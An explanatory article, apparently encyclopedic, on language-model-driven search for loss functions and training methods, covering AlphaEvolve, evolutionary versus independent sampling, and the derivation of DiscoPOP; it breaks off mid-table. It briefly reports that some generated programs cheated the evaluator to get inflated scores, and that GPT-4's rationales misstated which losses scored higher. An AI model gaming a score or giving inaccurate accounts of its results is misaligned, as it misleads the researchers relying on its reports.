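# Language-model-driven discovery of loss functions and training algorithms

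## What does a language model search over when it looks for a training method?

In language-model-driven discovery of training methods, a language model (a program such as GPT-4 or Gemini that produces text and code) writes new procedures for training other models. A computer trains a model with each procedure and scores the result, and the score goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The work grew out of meta-learning, or "learning to learn", an older field whose researchers use computation to look for learning procedures instead of deriving them by hand. Since about 2024, several groups have used language models this way to look for loss functions for chatbots, reinforcement-learning algorithms, and faster code for training Google's Gemini models.

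### One step of training

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Modern networks have billions of them, but one is enough to show how training works. Suppose a model predicts y by multiplying the input x by a single parameter w, and the only training example is x = 2 and y = 6. Training starts from w = 1, so the model predicts 2, which is 4 too low.

A loss function (also called an objective) turns that error into one number that training is meant to reduce. Squared error, (wx − y)², is a common choice, and here it equals 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as w rises. For squared error the slope is 2x(wx − y), which here is 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. The slope is negative, so raising w will lower the loss. The optimizer is the rule that converts this slope into a change in the parameter. Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer,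 multiplies the slope by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a learning rate of 0.05, w moves from 1 to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The prediction becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. With more steps, w approaches 3, where the loss is zero.

Each part of this procedure can be changed. If absolute error, |wx − y|, replaces squared error, the slope is −2 whenever the prediction is too low, regardless of the size of the error, so the same optimizer moves w only to 1.1 in its first step. Another option is to keep squared error and add momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. Plain gradient descent reaches 2.28 on its second step, but with half of the previous step carried over it reaches 2.68.

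The update rule is the full procedure that turns data or experience into changes to the model's parameters. It includes the loss and the optimizer. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, it also includes the method for estimating how good each action was.

### What a search can change

A search for a better training method can work on any of four things:

- the loss, with the rest of the training code held fixed;
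- the whole update rule;
- the training recipe, meaning the network's architecture, the schedule by which the learning rate rises and falls, the batch size and other settings;
- the implementation, meaning the code that carries out the same mathematics on a particular chip.

One search often changes several of these together. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that edits whole code files. One of its tasks was to improve a gradient-based program that looks for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Over 15 successive edits, the system swapped the optimizer, shrank the starting values, added a term to the loss that pulls the numbers towards integers and half-integers, and changed the ranges of the settings. It did noticeably worse when the researchers allowed it to edit only the loss.

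Changes to the loss, the update rule or the recipe can alter what the model learns as well as how fast it learns. A different loss rewards different answers, and a different architecture changes which functions the network can express. The optimizer's effect is less obvious, but a second toy model shows it. The model has two parameters, a and b, and predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂. Its one training example has x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and a target of 5, so every pair with 2a + b = 5 fits it perfectly. Gradient descent from zero, with small steps, moves a twice as fast as b because the slope for a is twice as steep, and it settles at a = 2, b = 1. An optimizer that uses only the sign of each slope moves both equally and settles at a = b = 5/3. Both models have zero loss, but for a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3, the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 5.

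Among the many solutions that fit the data equally well, a training method tends to reach one kind. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias, and it shows up in real networks too. *Identity Crisis* (2019) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates the slope from small random batches of data) with Adam and other popular optimizers, and found that they reached different perfect fits, with drastically different behaviour on test examples. Because some of the optimizers needed lower learning rates than SGD's usual one, the comparison included SGD at those lower rates, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the rate alone.

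*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) found that models trained with different optimizers on financial time series, where the signal is faint, could have statistically indistinguishable test losses while computing different functions. A search that compares candidates only by test loss cannot distinguish these models. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that researchers should make use of such differences by choosing optimizers partly for the kind of solution they tend to produce, as they already do with architectures.

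A change of implementation should affect only the computing resources that training uses. For example, chips multiply large matrices in blocks, and the block size considerably affects the speed. When Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write rules for choosing block sizes, the multiplication itself stayed the same by construction. A new implementation can still change the last digits of a result, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. Implementation changes are also much easier to test, because a program can time the new code and compare its output with the old code's, without training a model to the end to see whether it learned something better.

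### A problem inside a problem

Finding a loss, an update rule or a recipe is a problem on two levels. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, state it for losses, and the same form covers the other two. In slightly simplified notation, the task is to find

max over f of E[ η(π_K) | train(f) ]

Here f is a candidate, an untested program that the language model has proposed. π_K is the model after K steps of training with f, and η (eta) is that model's score on a task the researchers chose. E means the average, which is needed because two runs with the same f start from different random parameters, or see the data in a different order, and end with different scores.

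The inner loop is the training run, which adjusts parameters to make the candidate's loss small. The outer loop compares the scores of finished runs and uses them to choose the next candidates. The two loops must optimize different numbers. If candidate losses were judged by how low they get, a function that always returns zero would win, but the model would learn nothing from it because its slope is zero everywhere. So the score has to come from the evaluator, which is fixed code that the candidate cannot rewrite. For instance, when Lu and colleagues tried the idea on a small image classifier, the score was accuracy on validation images.

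The outer loop also takes more compute than the inner loop. The inner loop can follow a gradient, but there is usually no gradient from one program to a better one, so the outer loop has to propose a program, train a model with it and measure the result. A good estimate of the average in the formula takes several training runs per candidate, which increases the compute further.

### Tuning numbers, training a rule, writing code

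The oldest way to limit the computation a search needs is to fix the formula and tune only the numbers in it. Engineers call these numbers hyperparameters, as distinct from the parameters that training adjusts, and have good statistical tools for tuning them. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares such tools with language models. The researchers used autoresearch, a public project by Andrej Karpathy in which a language model edits the training script of a small language model with about 50 million parameters. They took 14 settings from the script, including the network's depth, its batch sizes and several learning rates. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, in five-minute trials, and the researchers repeated each search three times. They measured performance in bits per byte on validation text, where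 lower is better, and the default settings scored about 0.991.

| Method | What it could change | Mean best score |
|---|---|---|
| TPE, a classical statistical tuner | 14 numbers | 0.9768 |
| Random search | 14 numbers | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized language model | 14 numbers | 0.9904 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | the whole script | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | the whole script | 0.9770 |

When the language model could change only the 14 numbers, it stayed close to the defaults and did worse than random guessing. It did much better when it could edit the whole script. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the classical tuners without closing it. That seems too strict for Claude Opus 4.6, because the remaining gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the spread between repeats of either method, so it is fairer to call the two level. Still, this is one task with short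 runs, and the tuner did about as well as a frontier model while costing almost nothing to run. The tuner can only adjust those 14 numbers within a fixed formula, however, so it cannot produce a new loss.

A second approach replaces the formula with a neural network. The network takes in the gradient, and sometimes other signals, and outputs the change to each parameter. The outer loop trains this network. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016) used an LSTM, a type of network with a memory, which beat hand-designed optimizers on image data drawn from the same distribution as its training data. Such learned rules can use many signals at once, but they need a great many training runs. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), Goldie, Wang and colleagues compared several ways of finding reinforcement-learning algorithms and rated neural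 rules the most scalable but almost completely uninterpretable.

The third approach searches over formulas or programs, which people can read. Before language models could write usable code, researchers had to build a special language for the search by hand. *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a controller network to assemble optimizers from well-known primitives, and *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (2026) still uses such a language, with building blocks taken from mainstream rules. The choice of language determines much of what the search can find. A narrow language mostly yields variants of known methods. Nearly every candidate is useless when the language is as wide as that of AutoML-Zero, a 2020 system that assembled learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. Even a search that starts from human designs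 can be long. According to Goldie and colleagues, the search that produced the optimizer Lion evaluated 30,000 functions in a single run.

### What the language model adds, and what it may bring along

A language model writes ordinary Python, so the search doesn't need the hand-built language. The model makes edits informed by the papers and code in its training data instead of random mutations. Goldie and colleagues estimate that a typical search of this kind tests tens of candidates, whereas older program searches test thousands. Testing fewer candidates matters most in reinforcement learning, where each test requires running a simulated environment.

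A language model's knowledge shows in small corrections. Ferreira and colleagues also built a hybrid in which a language model could overrule a classical tuner's suggestions. In one trial the tuner proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and switched the network to a form of attention that uses less memory. The tuner could hardly have learned any of this from the scores alone. However, the language model supplied 32% of the trials in that run and 25% of the improvements, so its suggestions were no more likely than the tuner's to set a new best.

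Only capable models produce edits that mostly run. When models rewrote the whole script, 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's versions and 3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's ran out of memory. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, failed in 87 to 94% of its trials, mostly because its code crashed. *OPTScientist* (2026) lists invalid programs and hard-to-audit results among the persistent weaknesses of unrestricted code search. To address them, it returns to a restricted language, though a less restrictive one than earlier searches used.

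The same training data may also bias the search towards methods that people have already published. Goldie and colleagues asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to improve one component of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the result was very similar to PPO. Starting from Adam, the model produced an optimizer very close to Adam early in the search, and later candidates that used more of the available signals did worse. They also asked for an optimizer with 20 inputs, including how long training had run and how dormant (inactive) the neuron that each parameter feeds into was. That search started only from plain gradient descent; many candidates crashed, and the best one failed badly. For one other algorithm, they did not use the language model because no published method had the right form to serve as a starting point.

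Staying close to a known method can help on new tasks. The PPO-like component scored worst on the tasks used in the search but best on new ones, which is roughly what one would expect given its similarity to an algorithm that already works across many problems. These experiments do not settle how strongly language models tend toward known methods, because each search ran only once and o3-mini is considerably weaker than the models of 2026.

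Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. They report that language models can recombine and refine what they have seen, but that researchers disagree about whether they can go beyond it. Recombining known techniques may still lead to new results. Much of what AlphaEvolve put into its matrix program was familiar (a standard variant of Adam, random noise on the gradients, settings that rise and fall on a cosine curve), but the search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, which dated from 1969, needed 49.

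## How does the search loop work?

Most of these searches use a loop that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 with FunSearch. A language model wrote short Python functions, a program scored each one, and the best functions went into later prompts. FunSearch looked for mathematical constructions and for rules that pack items into bins. Novikov and colleagues report that it drew millions of samples from a small model, changed at most 10 to 20 lines of code, and needed a test that finished within 20 minutes on one CPU. A million 20-minute tests would take 38 years of CPU time. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits files of hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, so each test can run for hours on many chips. This makes it practical to search for training methods, which are tested by training a model.

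Without its engineering, the loop fits in a dozen lines:

```
database = { seed program, score }
while budget remains:
    parent, examples = select(database)
    prompt = task + examples with scores + parent with score
    edits  = language_model(prompt)
    child  = apply(edits, parent)
    if child crashes on a tiny test:              next turn
    if child does badly in a short training run:  next turn
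    model  = train(child)        # the inner loop
    score  = evaluate(model)     # fixed code
    add (child, score) to database
return best program in database
```

### Inside one turn

To set up AlphaEvolve, a person marks the parts of a program that the language model may change and writes the scoring function, which the model may not change. Novikov and colleagues illustrate one iteration of the loop with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains instructions, an earlier version of the program that reached 79.6% accuracy, and the current version, which reached 86.2%. The language model returns a short rationale (the network is small, so a larger one with some regularization should do better) and two edits. One edit increases the number of blocks in the network from three to six. The other replaces the optimizer Adam with AdamW, a variant that also pulls the parameters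 slightly towards zero.

Each edit contains the exact lines to remove and their replacements. The system can apply it by plain text replacement, and the model doesn't have to reproduce the rest of the file. The evaluator then trains the new network, and the system stores the program and its scores in the database.

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many proposals quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones. Users can add papers, equations or code samples to the prompt. A language model can also write part of the instructions, which AlphaEvolve improves in a separate database.

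AlphaEvolve runs many turns at once, so a slow test in one turn does not delay the others. But the best results often come from a chain of improvements, which can't run in parallel because each builds on the one before. If each of the 15 successive edits to the matrix-multiplication program had needed a three-hour test, the chain would have taken at least 45 hours, however many machines were free.

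### What the search remembers

The simplest way to remember past attempts is to keep them in a single conversation. The search that found DiscoPOP, a loss for training chatbots, added each new loss and its score to one conversation, and the language model replied with another loss. The model can follow its own earlier reasoning, but the prompt grows with every attempt. If each candidate takes 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the prompt holds about 200,000 tokens after 200 attempts, and the model has processed about 20 million in total.

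Early ideas can also steer later ones even without a conversation. Peran and colleagues note that FunSearch was sensitive to the model's own earlier outputs, and that only 4 of its 140 independent runs found its best-known result, a large cap set (a collection of grid points with no three in a line).

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep a population, which is a database of programs. Each turn draws one parent from it to edit and a few other programs as examples. The search can return to an older program when a line of edits stops producing improvements, but it needs a rule for choosing parents. Always choosing the best program may soon limit the search to small variations on one idea, while choosing too widely uses tests on low-scoring programs.

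One way to keep a lucky early program from crowding out the rest is to divide the programs into islands, which are separate populations with their own parents and offspring. The lucky program can still take over its own island, but several approaches develop side by side. The drawback is that each island gets only a share of the tests.

Another remedy is to keep an archive of programs that differ from one another. In MAP-Elites, the best-known version, the researcher picks a few features and divides their values into a grid, and the algorithm keeps the best program in each cell. A search for loss functions might use code length and memory use as features. A short loss then stays in the archive even if a longer one scores better, and it can become a parent later.

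AlphaEvolve's database draws on both ideas. Its developers found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one measure they cared about. They suggest that this helps because programs with different strengths give the language model more varied examples.

Older evolutionary systems needed hand-written rules for changing programs. The two standard operations are mutation, which alters one program, and crossover, which combines two. A language model can do both from a prompt instead. For mutation, the prompt contains a program and a request to improve it. For crossover, the prompt contains several programs, and the model can, for example, combine the learning-rate schedule of one with the loss of another and rename the variables so that the result runs.

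### What a test costs

On mathematical puzzles, the language model is the slowest part of the search loop. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, gave each candidate program a few seconds to run. Even with a limit of 20 seconds, generating the model's output took up most of the search time.

When the test is a training run, the balance reverses and testing costs more than the language model. For example, a search might try 200 candidate losses on a small language model, at assumed prices of $5 per million tokens and $2.50 per GPU-hour. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per proposal in three evolutionary systems. At 30,000 tokens, a proposal costs 15 cents and all 200 cost $30. If each test uses eight GPUs for three hours, it costs $60, and all 200 cost $12,000.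 That is 400 times the cost of the proposals, so testing would still cost more even if the prices were off by a factor of ten. Training each candidate from three random starts, to average out luck, raises the testing cost to $36,000. With a single start, a test would cost the same as a proposal if it took just under four minutes on one GPU.

For this reason, AlphaEvolve can run tests in order of difficulty and drop a candidate as soon as it does badly. RLDiscover, a search for reinforcement-learning algorithms, also tests in stages. In the example, running each of the 200 candidates for five minutes on one GPU would cost about $42. Full tests of the best 20 would add $1,200, bringing the total to roughly a tenth of the original bill.

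Testing candidates on short training runs first saves compute, but the usefulness of this screening depends on how well short runs predict long ones. A lower learning rate, for instance, often gives worse results early in training and better results at the end. The short run would reject a candidate that behaves this way before it reached the full test.

### Does the search need evolution?

A much simpler method is to ask the model for a solution many times, independently, and keep the best one. If this works just as well as the search loop, the loop's database and selection rules add nothing.

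In several experiments, evolution did better than independent attempts. Novikov and colleagues ran a version of AlphaEvolve that started from the same initial program every time instead of building on its own results. It did worse than the full system on both tasks they tried, which were matrix multiplication and the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one (the kissing number problem). The system in *LLaMEA* (2024), which writes general-purpose optimization algorithms, clearly beat random sampling from GPT-4 over five runs of 100 model calls each. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs that divide up the capacity of a mobile network. Independent prompting gained little after the first few of its 64 attempts, while evolution kept improving.

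Comparing methods at equal numbers of attempts can favour evolution, though, because an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs and so uses more tokens. Oved and colleagues found that an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, about a sixth as many as an evolutionary proposal. They compared 600 logged runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks with 8,000 independent samples per task, first at equal numbers of proposals and then at equal numbers of tokens. The table gives evolution's best score divided by sampling's, as a range over the three systems. A value above 1 favours evolution.

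| Task | GPT-5 mini, equal proposals | GPT-5 mini, equal tokens | Second model, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles (spreading points out) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Sending data between clouds | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
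| Sharing GPUs between models | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage over independent sampling mostly disappears once both methods get the same number of tokens and cheating programs are excluded. Their figures suggest that equalizing tokens had little effect. With GPT-5 mini, it lowered the average ratio between the two methods only from 1.09 to 1.07. Excluding the cheating programs had a much larger effect. One of them appeared to schedule transactions five times better than the baseline, but it had placed only 3 of the 300. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution kept an average advantage of 30% at equal tokens. The comparison also stopped when the independent samples ran out, while the evolutionary runs were still improving, so the true margins are probably somewhat larger.

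A search over training methods should also be measured in training runs, or better, GPU-hours, rather than tokens. Six independent samples may use as many tokens as one evolutionary proposal, but in the example above they would need $360 of training where the proposal needs $60. Evolution therefore compares better with independent sampling when training is counted. How much better is hard to say, because none of these five tasks involves training a model. Peran and colleagues list expensive and noisy tests as an open question for the whole field. A Stanford group has compared evolution with independent sampling on language-model training itself.

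### Editing the best program so far

Hill Sampling, which Beck and colleagues propose, lies between independent sampling and full evolution. In each round, the model writes up to 512 edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. The method uses no islands or archive. The researchers tested it on three of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, using open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters.

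When packing 26 circles into a square, Hill Sampling reached a total radius of 2.63598 in under five hours on eight GPUs, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. On a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping functions, where lower is better, it reached 0.38090, compared with 0.38092. It fell short on a problem about sums and differences of sets, with 1.110 against 1.158. The first two margins are under 0.01%, so those results are better described as matches than wins. Still, Hill Sampling achieved them with small models and a very simple search method. Beck and colleagues also tried adding mechanisms to increase diversity, combine solutions and explore more, and found none of them necessary.

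The 2024 experiments in *LLaMEA* had already suggested this, since the best version of that system also kept a single program and replaced it only with a better one. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion across several domains. It warns that some apparent gains come from expert knowledge in the starting code or prompt, and that a fair comparison must give both methods that knowledge. Beck and colleagues saw this on the Erdős problem, where removing the starting code made results much worse, but on circle packing, removing the starting code and the expert prompt made no difference.

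Hill Sampling is affordable only when each test is cheap. Its circle-packing record took 7,168 candidates, and that many training runs at $60 each would cost about $430,000. The method also never retests its current best program, so one that scored well by luck would keep its place over candidates that are actually better.

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest why editing a good program works. They ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, including route planning, equation fitting and bin packing. The 72,000 model calls cost about $500 in total. The best predictor of a good final result was how often a run improved on its own best score, even slightly. This explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the model's score without any search.

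The novelty of a model's proposals did not by itself predict how well the search performed, and it helped only while the search stayed close to solutions that already worked. Weaker models tended to jump between distant ideas, occasionally making a big gain and then stalling for a long time. When the researchers mixed models to change how closely a run refined its solutions, performance changed as they had predicted, so the link between refinement and performance is more than a correlation. The models tested date from the time of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and newer ones may behave differently.

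A researcher with a fixed budget must also choose between one long search and many short ones. With 8,000 proposals, they can run one search for 8,000 turns or 40 searches for 200 turns each. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three strategies on five tasks over a grid of such splits. The best split varied with the task, the strategy and the budget. On one task, the same strategy performed worst with a single search and best with 40. Most papers report only one setting, so their rankings of search strategies may not hold at a different budget.

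### Changing the strategy during the search

If no fixed rule for choosing parents works everywhere, the search could change its rule as it goes. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, built a system that does so. It starts by picking parents at random. After a window of W turns (10 in a run of 100), it checks how far the best score has risen. If the rise is too small, GPT-5 writes new code for choosing parents and examples, using a record of earlier strategies and statistics on the current population. EvoX scores each strategy by

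J = (s_end − s_start) · log(1 + s_start) / √W

where s_start and s_end are the best scores at the start and end of the window. The logarithm gives more credit for gains made from a high starting score, where progress is usually harder.

One task was to write a filter that removes noise from a changing signal without lagging behind it. Random selection raised the score from 0.499 to about 0.53, where it stalled. EvoX then switched to editing only the best program, much as Hill Sampling does. This gained almost nothing, because that program was a simple moving average and small edits could not turn it into a different kind of filter. EvoX next began to pair programs with different strengths, such as a smooth but slow filter with a faster one. The model combined two established techniques, and the score rose by 0.119. Later strategies added 0.056 and 0.022. The final score was 34% higher than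 with random selection throughout.

Across eight mathematical and six systems tasks, EvoX had the best average in most comparisons with three other systems, though each average covers only three runs. In the EvoX paper's data, a simple baseline that picks parents at random with GPT-5 beat the average of OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on five of the six systems tasks and narrowly beat EvoX on one. The paper also gives two different averages for EvoX on the signal task with GPT-5, 0.711 and 0.658, and the lower one is below the 0.689 scored by a rival system, GEPA.

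Oved and colleagues compared systems including EvoX and OpenEvolve by tokens, with 40 runs per task instead of three. EvoX's lead over OpenEvolve ranged from zero to about 6%. An elaborate selection rule with a fixed design can evidently do worse than chance, but there is still little evidence for using a self-adjusting one.

A search can also change the language model that writes the candidates. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) presents EvoTune, which trains the model by reinforcement learning on the scores of its own programs while the search runs. On every task and with every model tested, EvoTune's 50 best programs scored higher than those from a FunSearch-style search with a fixed model.

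Beck and colleagues got a less encouraging result with a different training method, which tries random changes to the model's parameters and moves towards the ones that score well. On circle packing, the average program improved, but the best program got worse. The two findings may be compatible, since training can make a model both more reliable and less varied, and the average of 50 programs depends more on reliability than a single record does.

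## How was DiscoPOP found, and what does the loss compute?

DiscoPOP is a loss for the last stage of training a chatbot, in which a model that already follows instructions learns which answers people prefer. Lu and colleagues found it in 2024 by having GPT-4 write roughly 100 candidate losses and training a language model with each one. By then, other researchers had reduced the design of this stage mainly to choosing the shape of a single curve, and GPT-4's task was to propose better curves.

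### From preference pairs to a loss

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt and two answers, one of which a rater preferred. The usual way to describe such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer w to answer l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

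P(w beats l) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, engineers first train a separate reward model on the pairs. They then train the chatbot, π, to maximize

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

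Here y is an answer that π writes, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference model, as the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over π's own answers. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, the chatbot could drift towards strange answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or give one high-scoring answer every time.

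Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known solution to the objective above. Reversing its sign and dividing by β, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* does, turns the task into minimizing the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β. The best possible model is then

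π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the reward, and Z rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 80% and answer B 20%, with no other answers possible, and B's reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, the best model gives B 40%. With β = 0.5, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is smaller, and B gets 65%.

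For a real chatbot, Z is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

Both answers to a prompt have the same Z, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The reward difference is then β times the margin, ρ:

ρ = log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

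The margin ρ is how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer over the other one, compared with the reference model. In the example with β = 0.5, B rose from 20% to 65% and A fell from 80% to 35%. So ρ is log(0.65/0.20) − log(0.35/0.80), or about 2, and βρ recovers the reward difference of 1.

DPO puts βρ into the Bradley-Terry formula to get the probability of each of the raters' choices. It trains the model to maximize that probability by minimizing its negative logarithm, log(1 + e^(−βρ)).

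### Other curves

The logarithm in DPO comes from the Bradley-Terry assumption. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, dropped that assumption and treated the problem as classification, where the task is to predict which of two answers wins. Statisticians have many curves for training classifiers, and any suitable curve f gives a preference loss f(βρ). With x as shorthand for βρ, three published methods fit the pattern:

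| Method | f(x) | Slope at x = 0 | Effect at large x |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−x)) | −0.5 | keeps raising the margin, ever more weakly |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − x) | −1 | stops once x reaches 1 |
| IPO (squared) | (x − 1)² | −2 | pushes x back down to 1 |

The table simplifies SLiC by leaving out *SLiC-HF*'s (2023) cross-entropy term, which keeps the model close to its starting point. IPO targets a fixed margin over the reference model, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. In the form given here, with β = 0.05, that margin is ρ = 20.

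The curve affects training only through its slope. Each pair contributes β · f′(x) times the gradient of ρ, so a negative slope raises the margin, a positive slope lowers it, and a steeper slope has a stronger effect. DPO's slope is close to −1 for pairs the model gets badly wrong and close to 0 for pairs it gets clearly right. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make the model degenerate.

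Tang and colleagues require f to be convex, meaning that it never bends downwards and so has no separate dips, and to have a negative slope at zero. The slope at zero matters because the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so ρ is exactly zero for every pair. A negative slope there means that the first step raises the margins. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), a theoretical study of preference training, also assumes that the loss falls around the starting point, and notes that the common losses generally satisfy this.

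In Tang and colleagues' text summarization experiments, the choice of curve mattered less than the choice of β. All the curves reached similar peak performance, but at different values of β. In one test, performance peaked at about β = 1 with the squared loss and at about 10 with most of the others. A comparison at a single β can therefore favour whichever curve suits that value. The search for DiscoPOP fixed β at 0.05.

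### The search

Lu and colleagues first trained a small image classifier (ResNet-18) with each candidate loss for five passes over CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. GPT-4 started with label smoothing, which softens the targets so that the network is not trained toward complete certainty. It then tuned the amount of smoothing, tried a form of squared error that did better, and combined the two for another large gain. The three best losses also worked on other architectures and in runs of 100 passes. When the researchers withheld the scores, GPT-4 found worse losses and could not refine its ideas.

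For the main search, the prompt contained the code and scores of four human-written preference losses: DPO, SLiC, IPO and a variant of KTO. The instructions gave the value of β and told GPT-4 to be creative, to draw on the literature on classification losses, and to return a short rationale, a name and a Python function. A quick test checked that each function ran and returned one loss per pair. If a function failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.

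Each working candidate was then used to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that already followed instructions, on about 7,000 preference pairs. Each run made two passes over the data in batches of 128, or roughly 110 updates, and took half an hour on eight A100 GPUs. At that rate, 100 candidates need about 400 GPU-hours. Each candidate's score was the trained model's result on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10.

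This design tests candidate losses directly on the task they are meant for. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) instead searches over a family of losses with adjustable parameters and scores them on simulated robot control, where each test presumably takes less compute. It then transfers the result to language models.

Sakana AI, where two of the researchers worked, reports that Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 could also write suitable losses. The team chose GPT-4 to see what a frontier model could do.

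### How GPT-4 combined ideas

Lu and colleagues published the log of one run, though not the run that produced DiscoPOP. It contains 18 proposals. Four failed the initial test, and only one of the other 14 beat DPO's score of 7.888.

GPT-4 first added a safety margin to DPO's loss, an idea from the hinge loss (7.709). Later it summed the logistic and hinge losses (7.738), then summed them again with more weight on the logistic loss (7.856). It also tried a loss from object detection that concentrates on hard examples (7.841).

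The one success came from combining two ideas. GPT-4 first gave lower weight to what it called older samples, and this loss scored 7.872. The weights depended on a pair's position in the batch, which is unrelated to age. Its next proposal, PADLL, dropped position and gave lower weight to pairs with a negative margin, on the grounds that these might be outliers or errors. PADLL scored 7.941. It is DPO's loss multiplied by 0.9 for pairs with a margin of zero or more and by 0.45 for the rest.

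GPT-4's rationales are unreliable explanations of why a loss worked. After its first proposal scored 7.709, GPT-4 wrote that the proposal had outperformed the hinge loss and IPO, although both had scored higher, at 7.881 and 7.840. It also described the plain sum of the logistic and hinge losses as slightly better than DPO, although the sum was worse.

From all the runs, Lu and colleagues selected seven losses with scores between 7.900 and 7.978. The one they later named DiscoPOP ranked sixth, at 7.916. They chose it because it did consistently well on held-out tasks and had unusual properties, so people made the final choice, using information that the search did not have.

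### The formula

GPT-4 called the loss "log ratio modulated loss". It blends DPO's logistic curve with an exponential curve, and the balance between them depends on the margin:

f(x) = (1 − σ(x/τ)) · log(1 + e^(−x)) + σ(x/τ) · e^(−x), with x = βρ and τ = 0.05

When the margin x is clearly negative, σ(x/τ) is close to 0 and the loss is nearly the same as DPO's. When x is clearly positive, σ(x/τ) is close to 1 and the loss is nearly e^(−x). At x = 0, the two losses are weighted equally.

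The paper's equations contain two sign errors that could mislead anyone implementing the loss. The first version of the formula has σ(x/τ) − 1 where it should have 1 − σ(x/τ), though the next line corrects it. With the wrong sign, the loss would fall without limit as the model came to favour the rejected answers. The appendix reverses the sign inside the exponential.

GPT-4's original code has no τ. It multiplied ρ by β inside the logistic and exponential terms but not inside the sigmoid, so the weight was σ(ρ). After the search, Lu and colleagues rewrote the weight as σ(βρ/τ), with τ = 0.05. The two versions are identical at β = 0.05, the only value the search used, but differ at other values. With β = 2.5 and a margin of −10, DPO and the rewritten version both give a loss of 25. GPT-4's original gives more than 3 million, because the exponential term grows faster than its sigmoid weight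 shrinks.

### A hump at the starting point

The table compares DPO and DiscoPOP at several margins, computed from the two formulas.

| x | ρ at β = 0.05 | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss | DPO slope | DiscoPOP slope |
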